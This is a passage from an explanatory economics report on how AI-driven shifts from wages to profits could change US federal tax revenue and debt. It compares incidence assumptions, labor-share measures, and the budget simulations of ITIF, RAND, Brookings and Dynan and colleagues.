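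Earlier deductions give businesses a modest benefit. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 expensing rules cut the yearly cost of business assets by 2.3 percent, enough to raise investment by about 1.4 percent. The rules don't directly affect many companies that use AI, because a company that pays for AI by the month deducts the fee like a wage, with or without bonus depreciation. Expensing helps the supplier that buys the servers, which is why some members of Congress want to end it for data centers.

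### Who bears the employer's payroll tax?

The result in the first row of the table depends on who bears the payroll tax. Michel says economists generally expect workers to bear nearly all of it through lower pay. The U.S. Treasury's *Distribution of Families, Cash Income, and Federal Taxes under 2024 Current Law* makes the same assumption for both the employer's and the employee's halves of the tax. The assumption is less convincing for minimum-wage workers, whose employers can't legally cut their pay.

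Even if workers bear the whole tax, it can eliminate jobs. In the example, the company won't spend more than $100,000 on a worker, because software can do the job for that amount. She can keep the job by accepting $92,894 and bearing the entire tax. If she refuses, the company buys the software. With the labor supply response that Acemoglu and colleagues assume, a 7 percent pay cut reduces hours worked by about 5 percent. Michel accepts part of this when he writes that the tax "changes worker behavior", but he doesn't connect it to automation.

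### What average and top rates show

Michel's 17 percent is a tax rate on all of families' cash income, not on labor alone. He takes it from the U.S. Treasury table, where income tax is 10.3 percent of cash income and payroll tax is 7.1 percent. That cash income includes dividends, capital gains and Social Security benefits as well as wages, and the income tax includes tax on investments. If a fifth of the income tax falls on business and investment income, as Korinek and Lockwood estimate, and wages and benefits make up 70 percent of cash income, a closer estimate of the rate on labor would be about 22 percent.

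The 70 percent figure is a guess, but it roughly matches the U.S. Treasury's *Graphs of Distribution of Current Law Tax Burden and Income by Source* (2024). In those graphs, labor provides more than 75 percent of income for families between the 60th and 90th percentiles and a smaller share at the very top.

His figure of roughly 40 percent for corporate shares is correct as a top rate. On $100 of profit, a corporation pays $21. If it distributes the other $79, a shareholder in the highest bracket pays 23.8 percent of that, or $18.80, for a total of $39.80. The top rate on wages, including Medicare tax, is 40.8 percent, so a highly paid executive and a wealthy shareholder pay nearly the same rate on their next dollar. Few shares are taxed at the full 39.8 percent, however. If taxable owners still hold 37 percent of corporate stock, the average tax on distributed profit would be about 28 percent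 even if they all paid the top rate. Owners who hold their shares until they die never pay capital gains tax on the increase in value.

A top rate is useful for judging what the richest owners owe when they receive a dividend or sell shares, but it is little help in analyzing a company's choice between a clerk and a computer. The right measure for that choice is the marginal rate on new investment, though it leaves out profits above the normal return and so can't be used to tell how much tax a hugely profitable AI company pays. Because a company hires or replaces a whole worker, the closest equivalent for labor is the average tax on a whole job, which is roughly what the 25.5 percent figure measures.

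OpenAI's warning about lost revenue depends on average tax rates, which differ much less between labor and capital. Michel cites estimates by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that average effective rates on investment are mostly between the mid-20s and mid-30s in percentage terms. Watson cites the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that labor's overall rate was only slightly higher than capital's in 2018. Saez and Zucman, unlike Michel, generally favor higher taxes on the rich. If their estimate still holds, a shift of income toward profits would reduce government revenue far less than the 25.5 and 5 percent figures suggest.

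## How a shift from wages to profits changes tax revenue

The revenue the government loses when income moves from workers to owners depends on the average tax rate each of them pays. Call the labor share s, the average tax rate on labor income tL and the average rate on all other income tK. Then:

revenue ÷ income = tL × s + tK × (1 − s)

Suppose the tax rate on labor income (tL) is 25 percent, the rate on capital income (tK) is 15 percent, and labor's share of income is 60 percent. If the labor share drops to 50 percent, revenue drops from 21 to 20 percent of income. Each dollar that moves from labor to capital reduces revenue by the difference between the two rates, which is 10 cents here, so revenue falls only if tL is higher than tK.

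The formula gives revenue as a share of income, and income can grow. In the example, 5 percent growth would make up the loss in dollars, because 20 percent of $105 is $21, which is what the government used to collect from $100.

This formula requires average tax rates rather than effective marginal rates. Acemoglu and colleagues' 5 percent rate for equipment and software leaves out profits above the normal return, and their 25.5 percent rate for labor includes the cost of benefits that workers don't value, a cost that brings in no revenue. With those rates, a ten-point fall in the labor share would appear to reduce annual revenue by about $680 billion in a $33 trillion economy. With average rates of 25 percent on labor and 20 percent on capital, the loss would be $165 billion.

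Federal receipts give a rough estimate of the actual average tax rates on labor and capital. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), the economy is about $33 trillion, and pay and benefits are about half of national income. Taxes on labor raised about $4.1 trillion in fiscal 2026, or 25 percent of pay and benefits. Corporate tax and the part of the income tax that falls on business and investment income raised about $950 billion, or 6 percent of the other half of national income.

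The 6 percent rate is too low to use for company profits because the non-labor half of national income includes depreciation, sales taxes and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, none of which the federal government taxes as income. Saez and Zucman found a much smaller gap between the tax rates on labor and capital, partly because they also count state and local taxes, including property tax. If the 25 and 6 percent rates did apply, the federal government would lose about $63 billion a year for each one percent of national income that moved from labor to capital. If that income became corporate profit and the government collected the full 21 percent, the loss would be about $13 billion, before counting any tax on shareholders.

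### Following one salary

The single worker on $100,000 from the earlier examples costs her employer $107,650. If AI takes over her job and she finds no other, the government loses $13,170 in income tax and $15,300 in payroll tax, or $28,470 a year. Whether it gets that money back depends on who receives the $107,650. The table shows the tax collected if the whole amount goes to each destination in turn. It includes only this year's federal tax on the companies and shareholders who receive the money.

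| Where the $107,650 goes | Corporate tax | Shareholders' tax | Change in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividends, if all shareholders owe the top rate | $22,607 | $20,240 | +$14,377 |
| Dividends, if 37% of shares belong to people who owe the top rate and the rest to funds that owe nothing | $22,607 | $7,489 | +$1,626 |
| Profit the company keeps, while shareholders hold on to their shares | $22,607 | $0 | −$5,863 |
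| Dividends to tax-exempt shareholders | $22,607 | $0 | −$5,863 |
| Fees to an AI supplier that makes losses | $0 | $0 | −$28,470 |
| Lower prices for customers | $0 | $0 | −$28,470 |

Revenue can rise because the government taxes distributed profit twice. The top rate of 23.8 percent is a reasonable guess for shareholders who owe tax. The richest tenth of households hold 59 percent of all wealth, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so much of the taxable dividends probably goes to people in high brackets. But if only 37 percent of shares have taxable owners, as Acemoglu and colleagues estimate, the government roughly breaks even. If those owners paid 15 percent instead of 23.8, the government would lose about $1,100.

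When the company keeps its profit, shareholders owe tax on their gains only when they sell their shares, and some gains are never taxed. The company can also defer the corporate tax on the $107,650 by spending that money on new servers and deducting the full cost immediately.

Foreign shareholders do not fit any single row of the table. They usually owe the United States a withholding tax on dividends, often 15 percent under a treaty, which would bring the total to about $35,400, more than the government lost. They generally owe no U.S. tax on gains from selling their shares, so in that case the government collects only the corporate tax.

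The loss is much larger when the money goes to an AI supplier that isn't yet profitable. The employer deducts the fee just as it deducted the salary, so its taxable profit doesn't change, and the supplier has no profit to tax. Some of the tax may arrive later, since the fee reduces the losses that the supplier can deduct once it becomes profitable. The supplier's spending may also bring in tax. An engineer's salary is subject to income and payroll tax, but much of the money spent on imported servers leaves the country. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023.

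A foreign supplier would create a more lasting gap. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models a country such as Britain that rents its AI from abroad. The profit leaves the country as license fees, which local companies deduct, so the country's corporate tax doesn't apply to most of it. Most of the simulations assume that these fees equal about an eighth of output, which Wossnig considers cautious. The effect is mostly the opposite for the United States, because profitable American suppliers would owe US tax on fees from foreign customers.

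Competition can also force companies to pass the whole saving on to customers. If rival insurers all replace their clerks and cut premiums by the amount they save, none of them reports a higher profit. Customers save money, but that saving isn't taxable income. If they spend it elsewhere, it becomes somebody's wages or profit, and the government recovers some of the lost tax. Lower prices would also slow the growth of Social Security benefits, which rise each year with consumer prices.

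A real company would divide the money among several of these uses. If it pays part to a loss-making supplier and the rest to shareholders who owe the top rate, the government breaks even when the AI costs about $36,000 a year. If the AI costs more, the government loses revenue, even though the remaining profit is taxed as heavily as possible.

The result also depends on how much the displaced worker earned. A clerk earning $40,000 costs her employer $43,060, and income and payroll taxes take $8,740 of that, or 20.3 percent. If automation turned the full $43,060 into taxable profit, the 21 percent corporate tax would raise slightly more than those taxes did, even if shareholders paid nothing. For someone earning $400,000, taxes take about 33 percent of the employer's cost, so the corporate tax alone would raise much less than the taxes it replaced. Automating well-paid office work therefore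 threatens revenue more, per dollar of pay, than automating low-paid work.

Whether the displaced worker finds a new job affects tax revenue at least as much as the tax on shareholders does. Suppose the worker who earned $100,000 finds a job at $70,000. She and her new employer pay $17,280 in income and payroll taxes, so the government's loss shrinks from $28,470 to $11,190. The corporate tax on her old employer's extra profit would then exceed that loss, even if shareholders paid no tax.

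Even when total revenue rises, the trust funds for Social Security and Medicare's hospital insurance would lose the full $15,300 of payroll tax unless Congress transferred money to them from the general budget.

### How far the labor share would have to fall

In May 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy group in Washington, published a calculation meant to show that AI is unlikely to erode the tax base. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* works out how far the labor share would have to fall before the government collected fewer dollars than it did at the start.

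ITIF's model starts with a labor share of 57 percent, the 2023 figure, and federal revenue of about $4.7 trillion, and assumes the economy grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024. If the labor share stayed at 57 percent, revenue would rise to about $4.9 trillion after a year. ITIF lowers the share one percentage point at a time, subtracting 17 cents of tax for every dollar workers no longer earn, until revenue drops below $4.7 trillion. In the first year, this happens when the share reaches about 52 percent. If the share then stopped falling, growth would bring revenue back above $4.7 trillion the following year. To keep revenue below that level for a decade, the share would have to keep falling, to about 21 percent by year ten.

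These results depend almost entirely on the growth rate. Federal revenue in the model is about 17 percent of GDP, and ITIF's tax rate on labor is also 17 percent, so the two cancel. After n years of growth at rate g, the labor share can therefore fall by 1 − 1/(1 + g)ⁿ before revenue drops below its starting level. Growth averaged about 4.5 percent a year over ITIF's period, including inflation. At that rate, the labor share can fall 4.3 points in one year, to 52.7 percent, and about 35 points in ten, to 21.6 percent. These figures differ slightly from ITIF's because ITIF used whole-number steps.

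ITIF's model assumes that income shifted from workers to owners is untaxed, which weakens ITIF's own case. If the government collected even 10 percent of that income, each dollar shifted would cost it 7 cents instead of 17, and the labor share would have to fall to about 47 percent in the first year. By year ten, even a labor share of zero would not be enough, because revenue would still exceed $4.7 trillion.

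The 17 percent tax rate on labor errs in the other direction. With a labor share of 57 percent, that rate would mean labor supplies only 57 percent of federal revenue, while the better estimate is about three quarters. Matching that estimate requires a rate of about 22 percent. With that rate and still no tax on capital, revenue would drop below its starting level if the labor share fell below about 54 percent in the first year or 30 percent in the tenth.

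The choice of benchmark matters more than either tax rate. ITIF compares each later year's revenue with the first year's dollar amount, so it treats the budget as safe if revenue doesn't shrink, even though prices, the population and the number of retirees all grow. At ITIF's growth rate, the economy would be about 55 percent larger in dollars after ten years. The government would then collect about $7.3 trillion a year if the labor share were unchanged. At a labor share of 21 percent, it would still collect only about $4.7 trillion, which is $2.6 trillion a year less.

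If the labor share fell by much less, from 57 to 52 percent over the decade, ITIF's method would show revenue rising to about $6.9 trillion. That is far above the starting level, but about $360 billion a year less than the government would have collected with a stable labor share. Tax on the extra profits would reduce the loss, and if AI made the economy grow faster, revenue would grow faster too. ITIF's calculation shows that revenue is unlikely to fall in dollars, but it is weak evidence that revenue will keep up with spending.

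ITIF argues more convincingly that displaced workers will find new jobs. Re-employment can restore most of the lost tax, as the example of the worker who moved to a $70,000 job shows. *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment by Tawil (2026), offers some historical support, reporting that about 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But Tawil also describes hand weavers in the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after mechanized looms spread. New jobs don't always go to the people who lost the old ones, or pay as well.

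### What has happened to the labor share

ITIF also notes that the labor share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023. Michel goes further, saying that the data do not show labor losing to capital. Official figures for 2026 show the lowest labor share on record, but ITIF, Michel and the official figures all use different measures.

| Measure | Earlier level | Latest level |
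| --- | --- | --- |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: workers' share of business output, gross | Roughly 60 to 65% from World War II to 2001 | 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Commerce Department: employees' share of the whole economy's income, gross | At least half in every year since 1929 | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| ITIF: labor share, gross | Mostly 57 to 64% since the 1950s | 57% in 2023 |
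| Michel: labor share after depreciation and taxes, net | Average of 69% | Near the average |

The labor share in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. The series goes back to 1947. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts the share at 63.9 percent at the start of 2000. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a November speech that the decline began in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share was already mostly between 54 and 57 percent by the 2010s. Most of the fall since 2000 therefore came long before companies used generative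 AI.

The decline has sped up recently. The share was 53.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, a record low at the time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and fell another full point in six months. ITIF puts the average decline over 73 years at 0.1 point a year, but that period ends in 2023 and leaves out this drop. Quarterly figures fluctuate and the bureau revises them, so six months don't establish a new trend.

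The Commerce Department's measure is lower because it counts only employees and compares their pay with the income of the whole economy, including the rental value of homes. International Business Times reports that, by this measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half of the economy's income.

Michel's net measure looks more stable because it leaves out depreciation, which rises as the stock of short-lived equipment and software grows. Suppose an economy produces $100, pays workers $60 and loses $10 to wear and tear. Later it still produces $100, but workers get $58 and $16 goes to replacing worn-out computers. The gross labor share has fallen from 60 to 58 percent, while the net share has risen from 67 to 69 percent.

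Net income is the better measure of who is gaining, because money used to replace equipment can't be spent on anything else. For tax revenue, a stable net share is less reassuring than Michel suggests. In the example, wages fell by $2, and owners' income after depreciation fell from $30 to $26. Companies can deduct the cost of the equipment they replace, so taxable wages and taxable profits both shrank relative to the size of the economy.

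Depreciation can't explain all of the recent fall, because profits have also reached a record. Corporate profits after tax were 12.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7 percent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000, according to Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026). Profits from current production, which exclude depreciation, grew by $384 billion in the second quarter and another $206 billion in the third, at annual rates, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). These figures make it harder to argue, as Michel does, that income isn't moving toward capital.

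Corporate tax receipts fell again in fiscal 2026, to $381 billion, despite record profits, after the 2025 tax law allowed bigger deductions. Baker's figure implies after-tax profits of about $4 trillion a year, so the federal corporate tax equaled less than 9 percent of pre-tax profits. Part of the gap between that and the 21 percent federal rate exists because the profit figure includes foreign earnings, which the United States taxes lightly, and the profits of companies whose owners pay the tax on their individual returns. The jump in income tax payments outside paychecks suggests that the Treasury also collected some of the money from shareholders. Still, the $22,607 of corporate tax in the salary example looks higher than what the government would collect right away.

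### Whether AI is already reducing jobs or pay

The labor share can fall for reasons other than AI. Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes the gains to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic and investment in equipment. Baker points to weaker unions, less competition, stronger patents and copyrights, and lower corporate taxes.

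Industry data suggest that AI explains only part of the rise in profits. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, while GDP grew by 53.5 percent, not adjusted for inflation, profits rose by 303 percent in computers and electronics and by 270 percent in the information industry. AI spending has probably contributed to those increases. But Baker also reports that profits rose by 590 percent in fossil fuels and by 292 percent in chemicals, mostly drug companies, where AI is an unlikely cause.

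Tawil mentions two other economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, who argue that AI has begun to affect productivity statistics, and Phillips notes that some researchers think it is already holding down pay. These claims are compatible with Daco's view. He expects the labor share to fall further if a few large companies continue to capture most of the gains, and he thinks it could go below 50 percent.

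Pay has been weak lately, though it hasn't collapsed. Hourly compensation rose by 1.3 percent after inflation during 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the second quarter of 2026, compensation grew by 2.6 percent before inflation, which Daco described as flat or slightly down in real terms. He blamed higher oil prices for the inflation. Business output grew by 1.7 percent in the same quarter, while hours worked rose by only 0.3 percent. AI, older software or caution about hiring could each have produced this pattern.

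The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns young workers. In a November 2025 paper that Tawil summarizes, Stanford researchers found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Employment of older workers and of people in less exposed occupations did not fall in the same way. We would expect this pattern if companies used AI for routine junior tasks. Tawil notes that other researchers dispute AI's role, and companies that hired heavily during the pandemic had other reasons to hire fewer graduates.

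The wider job market shows no wave of layoffs. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to their lowest level in decades around the start of December 2026, according to International Business Times. But graduates who can't find a job usually can't file a claim, so low claims are a poor test of the Stanford finding and can coincide with the weak hiring that Roytburg describes. Fewer openings for 23-year-olds reduce tax revenue only slightly at first, because workers that age earn less than experienced workers and pay lower rates of income tax. The loss would grow if they never reached the salaries that older colleagues earn today.

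AI's abilities have grown faster than its measured effects on employment. Tawil reports that on 220 professional tasks OpenAI used to test its models, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as good as or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time. Companies still have to reorganize work around such systems before payrolls change. Some researchers expect this to take decades and others expect it within ten years, and the modest effects so far are consistent with both forecasts.

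Acemoglu, one of the more skeptical economists, has become somewhat less skeptical. In July he said that AI's progress around the turn of the year had surprised him and that AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of jobs within ten years (Guggenheim 2026, *AI & Tech Brief*). He still called it unrealistic that AI would do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a prediction he attributed to Anthropic's Amodei.

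If workers lost a tenth of all pay at today's levels and found no other work, the government would lose about $410 billion a year in taxes on labor, enough to matter for the budget even without a collapse in employment. If the roughly $1.6 trillion that employers no longer paid became profit, a full 21 percent corporate tax would recover about $345 billion of the lost revenue. At the rate of about 9 percent that the government collected in fiscal 2026, the tax would recover only about $145 billion, leaving a gap of $265 billion before any tax on shareholders. New jobs for the displaced workers would narrow the gap, while lower prices and payments to loss-making suppliers would widen it by reducing how much of the $1.6 trillion became taxable profit.

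## What budget simulations of AI project

The example in which a tenth of all pay becomes profit holds the size of the economy fixed. Budget simulations also let growth, prices or government spending change, and two from the summer of 2026 reach opposing conclusions. Price and Suresh, at RAND, warn that federal revenue is highly vulnerable to AI that replaces workers. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner find that AI lowers the projected federal debt in all four of their scenarios.

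### RAND: new jobs and the price of AI

Price and Suresh distinguish four cases, based on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the owners of AI charge monopoly prices or competition pushes the price down to what the AI costs to run. They study a hypothetical economy in which AI has replaced all human labor, and a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

The table gives the yearly change in federal revenue in each case for the worker on $100,000 from the earlier examples. It assumes that the AI costs almost nothing to run, that a monopolist pays the full 21 percent tax on its profit, and that a worker who finds a new job earns $70,000. It leaves out tax on shareholders.

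| Price of the AI | Worker finds a new job | Worker finds no job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monopoly price | +$11,417 | −$5,863 |
| Price at cost | −$11,190 | −$28,470 |

The one gain in the table comes from taxing two incomes, the new salary and the monopolist's profit, where there used to be one. But it takes time for a displaced worker to start earning the new salary. Price and Suresh conclude that the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers find jobs with similar pay. They also expect people who lose their pay to spend less, which would hurt other businesses and further reduce tax revenue.

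If workers earning a tenth of all pay lost their jobs at once and needed six months to find equivalent ones, the government would lose about $205 billion in tax, plus whatever it spent on benefits. The loss would be temporary, and its severity would depend on how fast the jobs disappeared. In a follow-up RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. If jobs accounting for 10 percent of pay disappeared evenly over that period and each job search took six months, the cost would be about $14 billion a year, far less than that of a recession. It would be higher if AI mainly displaced lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals, as Wenger expects.

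The brief also estimates that taxes on labor provide about two-thirds of federal revenue, compared with 84 percent in the August study. Based on fiscal 2026 revenue, a 10 percent drop in labor taxes would cost the government about $360 billion under the lower estimate and $450 billion under the higher one.

Full displacement would be much more serious, because the government would lose the roughly $4.1 trillion it collects from labor at fiscal 2026 levels. If every dollar of pay became profit and companies paid the full 21 percent, corporate tax would recover all but about $650 billion of that. At the roughly 9 percent the government actually collected, the gap would be about $2.65 trillion, or half of all revenue. If AI sold at cost, there would be little extra profit to tax. These figures hold only if the economy stays the same size, which is unlikely if machines can do all the work.

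Price and Suresh say that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. Doubling the statutory rate would bring it to 42 percent, close to the top rate on wages. But taxes take 26.4 percent of the employer's cost for a $100,000 job and 33 percent for a $400,000 job, so for most professionals a corporate rate of 26 to 33 percent would replace the lost tax if companies paid it in full. Companies currently pay much less than the statutory rate, and doubling what they actually pay would still leave it below 18 percent of profits. To replace the lost tax, Congress would have to change deductions as well as the rate.

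If AI is cheap, newcomers could undercut existing companies with AI services that earn little or no profit, so corporate tax receipts would fall along with taxes on wages. Price and Suresh warn that if prices dropped broadly, GDP and federal revenue could shrink in dollars even if the economy produced as much as before. The government's debt would not shrink, so if prices and incomes fell by 10 percent, a debt equal to 100 percent of GDP would rise to 111 percent without any new borrowing.

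The Federal Reserve would probably resist a general fall in prices, because it aims for 2 percent inflation. AI services could still become much cheaper while other prices rose. Price and Suresh suggest using monetary or fiscal tools to prevent a deflationary spiral, but with caution about adding to the debt. A loss of corporate profits in industries that AI undercuts seems more plausible than a long fall in all prices.

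### Official projections and the next ten years

The official US budget forecast, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), already assumes that productivity will grow slightly faster as businesses adopt generative AI. According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO added 0.1 percentage point a year over the coming decade to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. After ten years, businesses outside farming would produce about 1 percent more than they would have without AI. CBO also expects unemployment to fall from 4.6 percent in 2026 to 4.2 percent, so its forecast does not include mass layoffs from AI.

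CBO (2026) projects that, even with this help, debt held by the public would rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. Yearly interest payments would roughly double, from $1.04 trillion to $2.14 trillion.

The Trump administration expects the economy to grow 3 percent a year after inflation, while others assume 2 percent. AI appears to be a significant reason for its forecast, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). With this growth, higher tariffs and lower interest rates, the deficit would halve in ten years instead of doubling. But refunds have already reduced tariff revenue, and lower interest rates would be unusual in an AI boom because faster growth generally pushes rates up.

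Outside economists expect smaller gains. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, roughly a tenth of what the government borrowed in fiscal 2026. They warn that growth may raise revenue less if the income goes to capital. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) adds that tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold much of that capital.

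A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, models four AI scenarios over ten years. It includes effects that simpler models leave out, such as longer lives, changes in how many people work and higher defense spending. People who live longer collect Social Security and Medicare for longer, which could cancel some of the benefit of growth. GDP growth affects deficits in the model far more than any other assumption. AI could reduce deficits by up to $2.2 trillion by 2036, but more than half of that saving is in doubt, according to *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove 2026). Even the full amount would be less than a tenth of the $24 trillion in debt growth that the Congressional Budget Office expects over the same period.

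### Four scenarios for the national debt

Dynan and colleagues look 30 years ahead, starting from the official projection that debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in 2056. They then add effects of AI beyond the small effect already included in that projection. They do not estimate how likely each scenario is.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Reduction in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
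| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 126% |
| Job losses, with new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 126% |
| Gains go to capital | 1 point | 6% | Owners in the richest fifth | 126% |

With shared growth, GDP ends up about 16 percent larger than in the official projection, and debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP. Higher revenue accounts for only 2 of those 39 points. Rising incomes push some people into higher tax brackets, but this adds just 0.14 percent of GDP to yearly revenue after three decades. Slower growth in spending accounts for 30 points. The other 7 are what remains of the reduction from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after subtracting the cost of higher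 interest rates. If interest rates didn't rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

Spending lags behind GDP for several reasons. Social Security ties a new retiree's first benefit to wages, but later increases follow prices, so people who have already retired don't share in the growth. Fewer people are poor enough to qualify for Medicaid. In its scenarios, the Congressional Budget Office assumes that Medicare spending doesn't respond to the extra growth for the first ten years. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which includes defense, education and transportation, stood at 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 and shrinks to 4.5 percent by 2056.

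Unequal growth lowers the debt by 49 points, 10 more than shared growth does, because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The extra revenue outweighs the higher cost of Medicaid for people whose incomes don't rise.

Adding job losses to the scenario doesn't change the debt, but only because of the assumptions Dynan and colleagues make. In their scenario, AI leaves about 3 million people out of work at any time, but others work more hours or become more skilled, so GDP stays the same. The economists also leave out extra benefits for the unemployed. The result is therefore not evidence that layoffs are harmless to the budget. They note that debt would fall by less if the lost work reduced GDP.

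When all the gains go to capital, GDP grows by twice as much extra, ending up about 35 percent larger, but debt falls by the same 49 points. The reason is the tax rate on capital, which Dynan and colleagues build up in steps:

- New investments that earn only the normal return face a rate of about 10 percent, a rough average of 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings.
- Existing assets and profits above the normal return face 28 percent. Companies pay 21 percent, and shareholders pay about 9 percent of what is left, because they can delay or avoid much of their capital gains tax.
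- Half of the extra income is of each kind, for an average of 19 percent. The economists lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

If the government taxed the extra income at 25.9 percent instead, debt would end up at about 81 percent of GDP, below today's level and 94 points lower than in the official projection. The low tax on capital therefore leaves debt 45 points higher than the 25.9 percent rate would.

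Unequal growth without job losses lowers the debt by as much as growth in which AI takes workers' jobs, with half the extra productivity growth. When AI takes jobs, the shift of income to capital keeps the faster growth from lowering the debt further. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* mistakenly says that debt falls most when AI takes workers' jobs and sends the gains to the top. Its larger point, that taxing capital better would help the budget more than a special tax on AI, doesn't depend on this mistake.

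The scenario also leaves out part of the revenue loss OpenAI warned about. Machines replace 6 percent of workers, but the economists don't adjust for the lower tax on income that moves from those workers to owners. They say the effect might be small if the displaced workers were mostly low-paid. At today's average pay, taxing that income at 15 percent instead of 25 percent would cost the government about $98 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP, once the full 6 percent had been replaced. Because the losses build up slowly, they would add only 4 or 5 percent of GDP to the debt over 30 years, before interest. The shift would matter more if AI mainly replaced highly paid workers.

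### Why the two studies disagree

Price and Suresh estimate revenue, while Dynan and colleagues estimate debt relative to GDP, so both could be right about the same economy. But they also make different assumptions about how AI would change the economy.

| Assumption | Price and Suresh | Dynan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | Lost pay reduces economic activity | AI makes GDP 16 or 35% larger after 30 years |
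| Displacement | 10% of workers, or all of them | None, 2% or 6%, building up gradually |
| Re-employment | Cases with and without new jobs | Other workers or machines make up for all lost work |
| Prices | May fall broadly if AI sells at cost | No broad fall |
| Government spending | Not part of the revenue results | Grows more slowly than GDP |

Growth makes the largest difference to revenue. Suppose again that an economy has $60 of wages taxed at 25 percent and $40 of other income taxed at 15 percent, so the government collects $21. If a tenth of wages turns into profit, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 54 percent and revenue falls to $20.40. If wages stay the same and owners earn an extra $35, labor's share falls much further, to 44 percent, but revenue rises to $26.25. Price and Suresh worry mainly about profit that replaces wages, but in the scenarios of Dynan and colleagues,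 nearly all the new profit comes on top of existing wages.

Whether that extra revenue improves the budget depends on spending. In the example, the economy grows by 35 percent but revenue grows by only 25 percent. If the government used to spend $21 and its spending grew in line with the economy, it would now spend $28.35 and have to borrow $2.10.

Dynan and colleagues' results are just as sensitive to spending. If spending kept pace with GDP in the shared-growth scenario, 30 points of the 39-point improvement would disappear. They don't give the same breakdown for the scenario in which capital gets all the gains, but the boost to productivity growth is twice as large there, so slower spending growth probably accounts for close to 60 points, more than the entire 49-point improvement. If spending kept pace with GDP in that scenario, debt could end up higher than the 175 percent in the official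 projection.

Spending probably wouldn't keep up completely, because Congress would have to vote to make Social Security's formula more generous. But Dynan and colleagues note that discretionary spending and most smaller benefit programs have stayed roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, and they say the projected improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

The growth assumption is harder to judge. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, but GDP grows by 15 percent a year. At the tax rates in the example above, revenue would fall from 21 to 19.5 percent of income, but growth that fast would make up the lost revenue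 in about six months. Massive displacement without much growth therefore seems unlikely if AI is that capable.

Smaller losses without much growth are easier to imagine. A machine that does a $100 task for $95 replaces a worker but adds almost nothing to output, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. If most AI were like that for several years, the budget would look more like RAND's 10 percent case than any of the four debt scenarios. Growth also raises revenue only if it shows up as taxable income, and much of it wouldn't if competition turned most of the gains into lower prices.

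Neither study's projections include the cost of the help that voters might demand for people who lose their jobs. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab said in May that policymakers have to count this cost when they discuss AI's productivity gains (Fortune, 2026). Dynan and colleagues calculate that one form of help, paying every American $15,000 a year, would cost more than $5 trillion, close to total federal revenue in fiscal 2026.

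## Raising taxes on corporate income and capital gains

OpenAI suggests raising two existing taxes, the tax on corporate income and the tax on capital gains "at the top". So far neither tax collects much from the income AI generates. The best-known independent developers report losses, and their main suppliers deduct very large investments. Shareholders in both owe nothing on their gains until they sell.

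### Do AI developers pay corporate tax?

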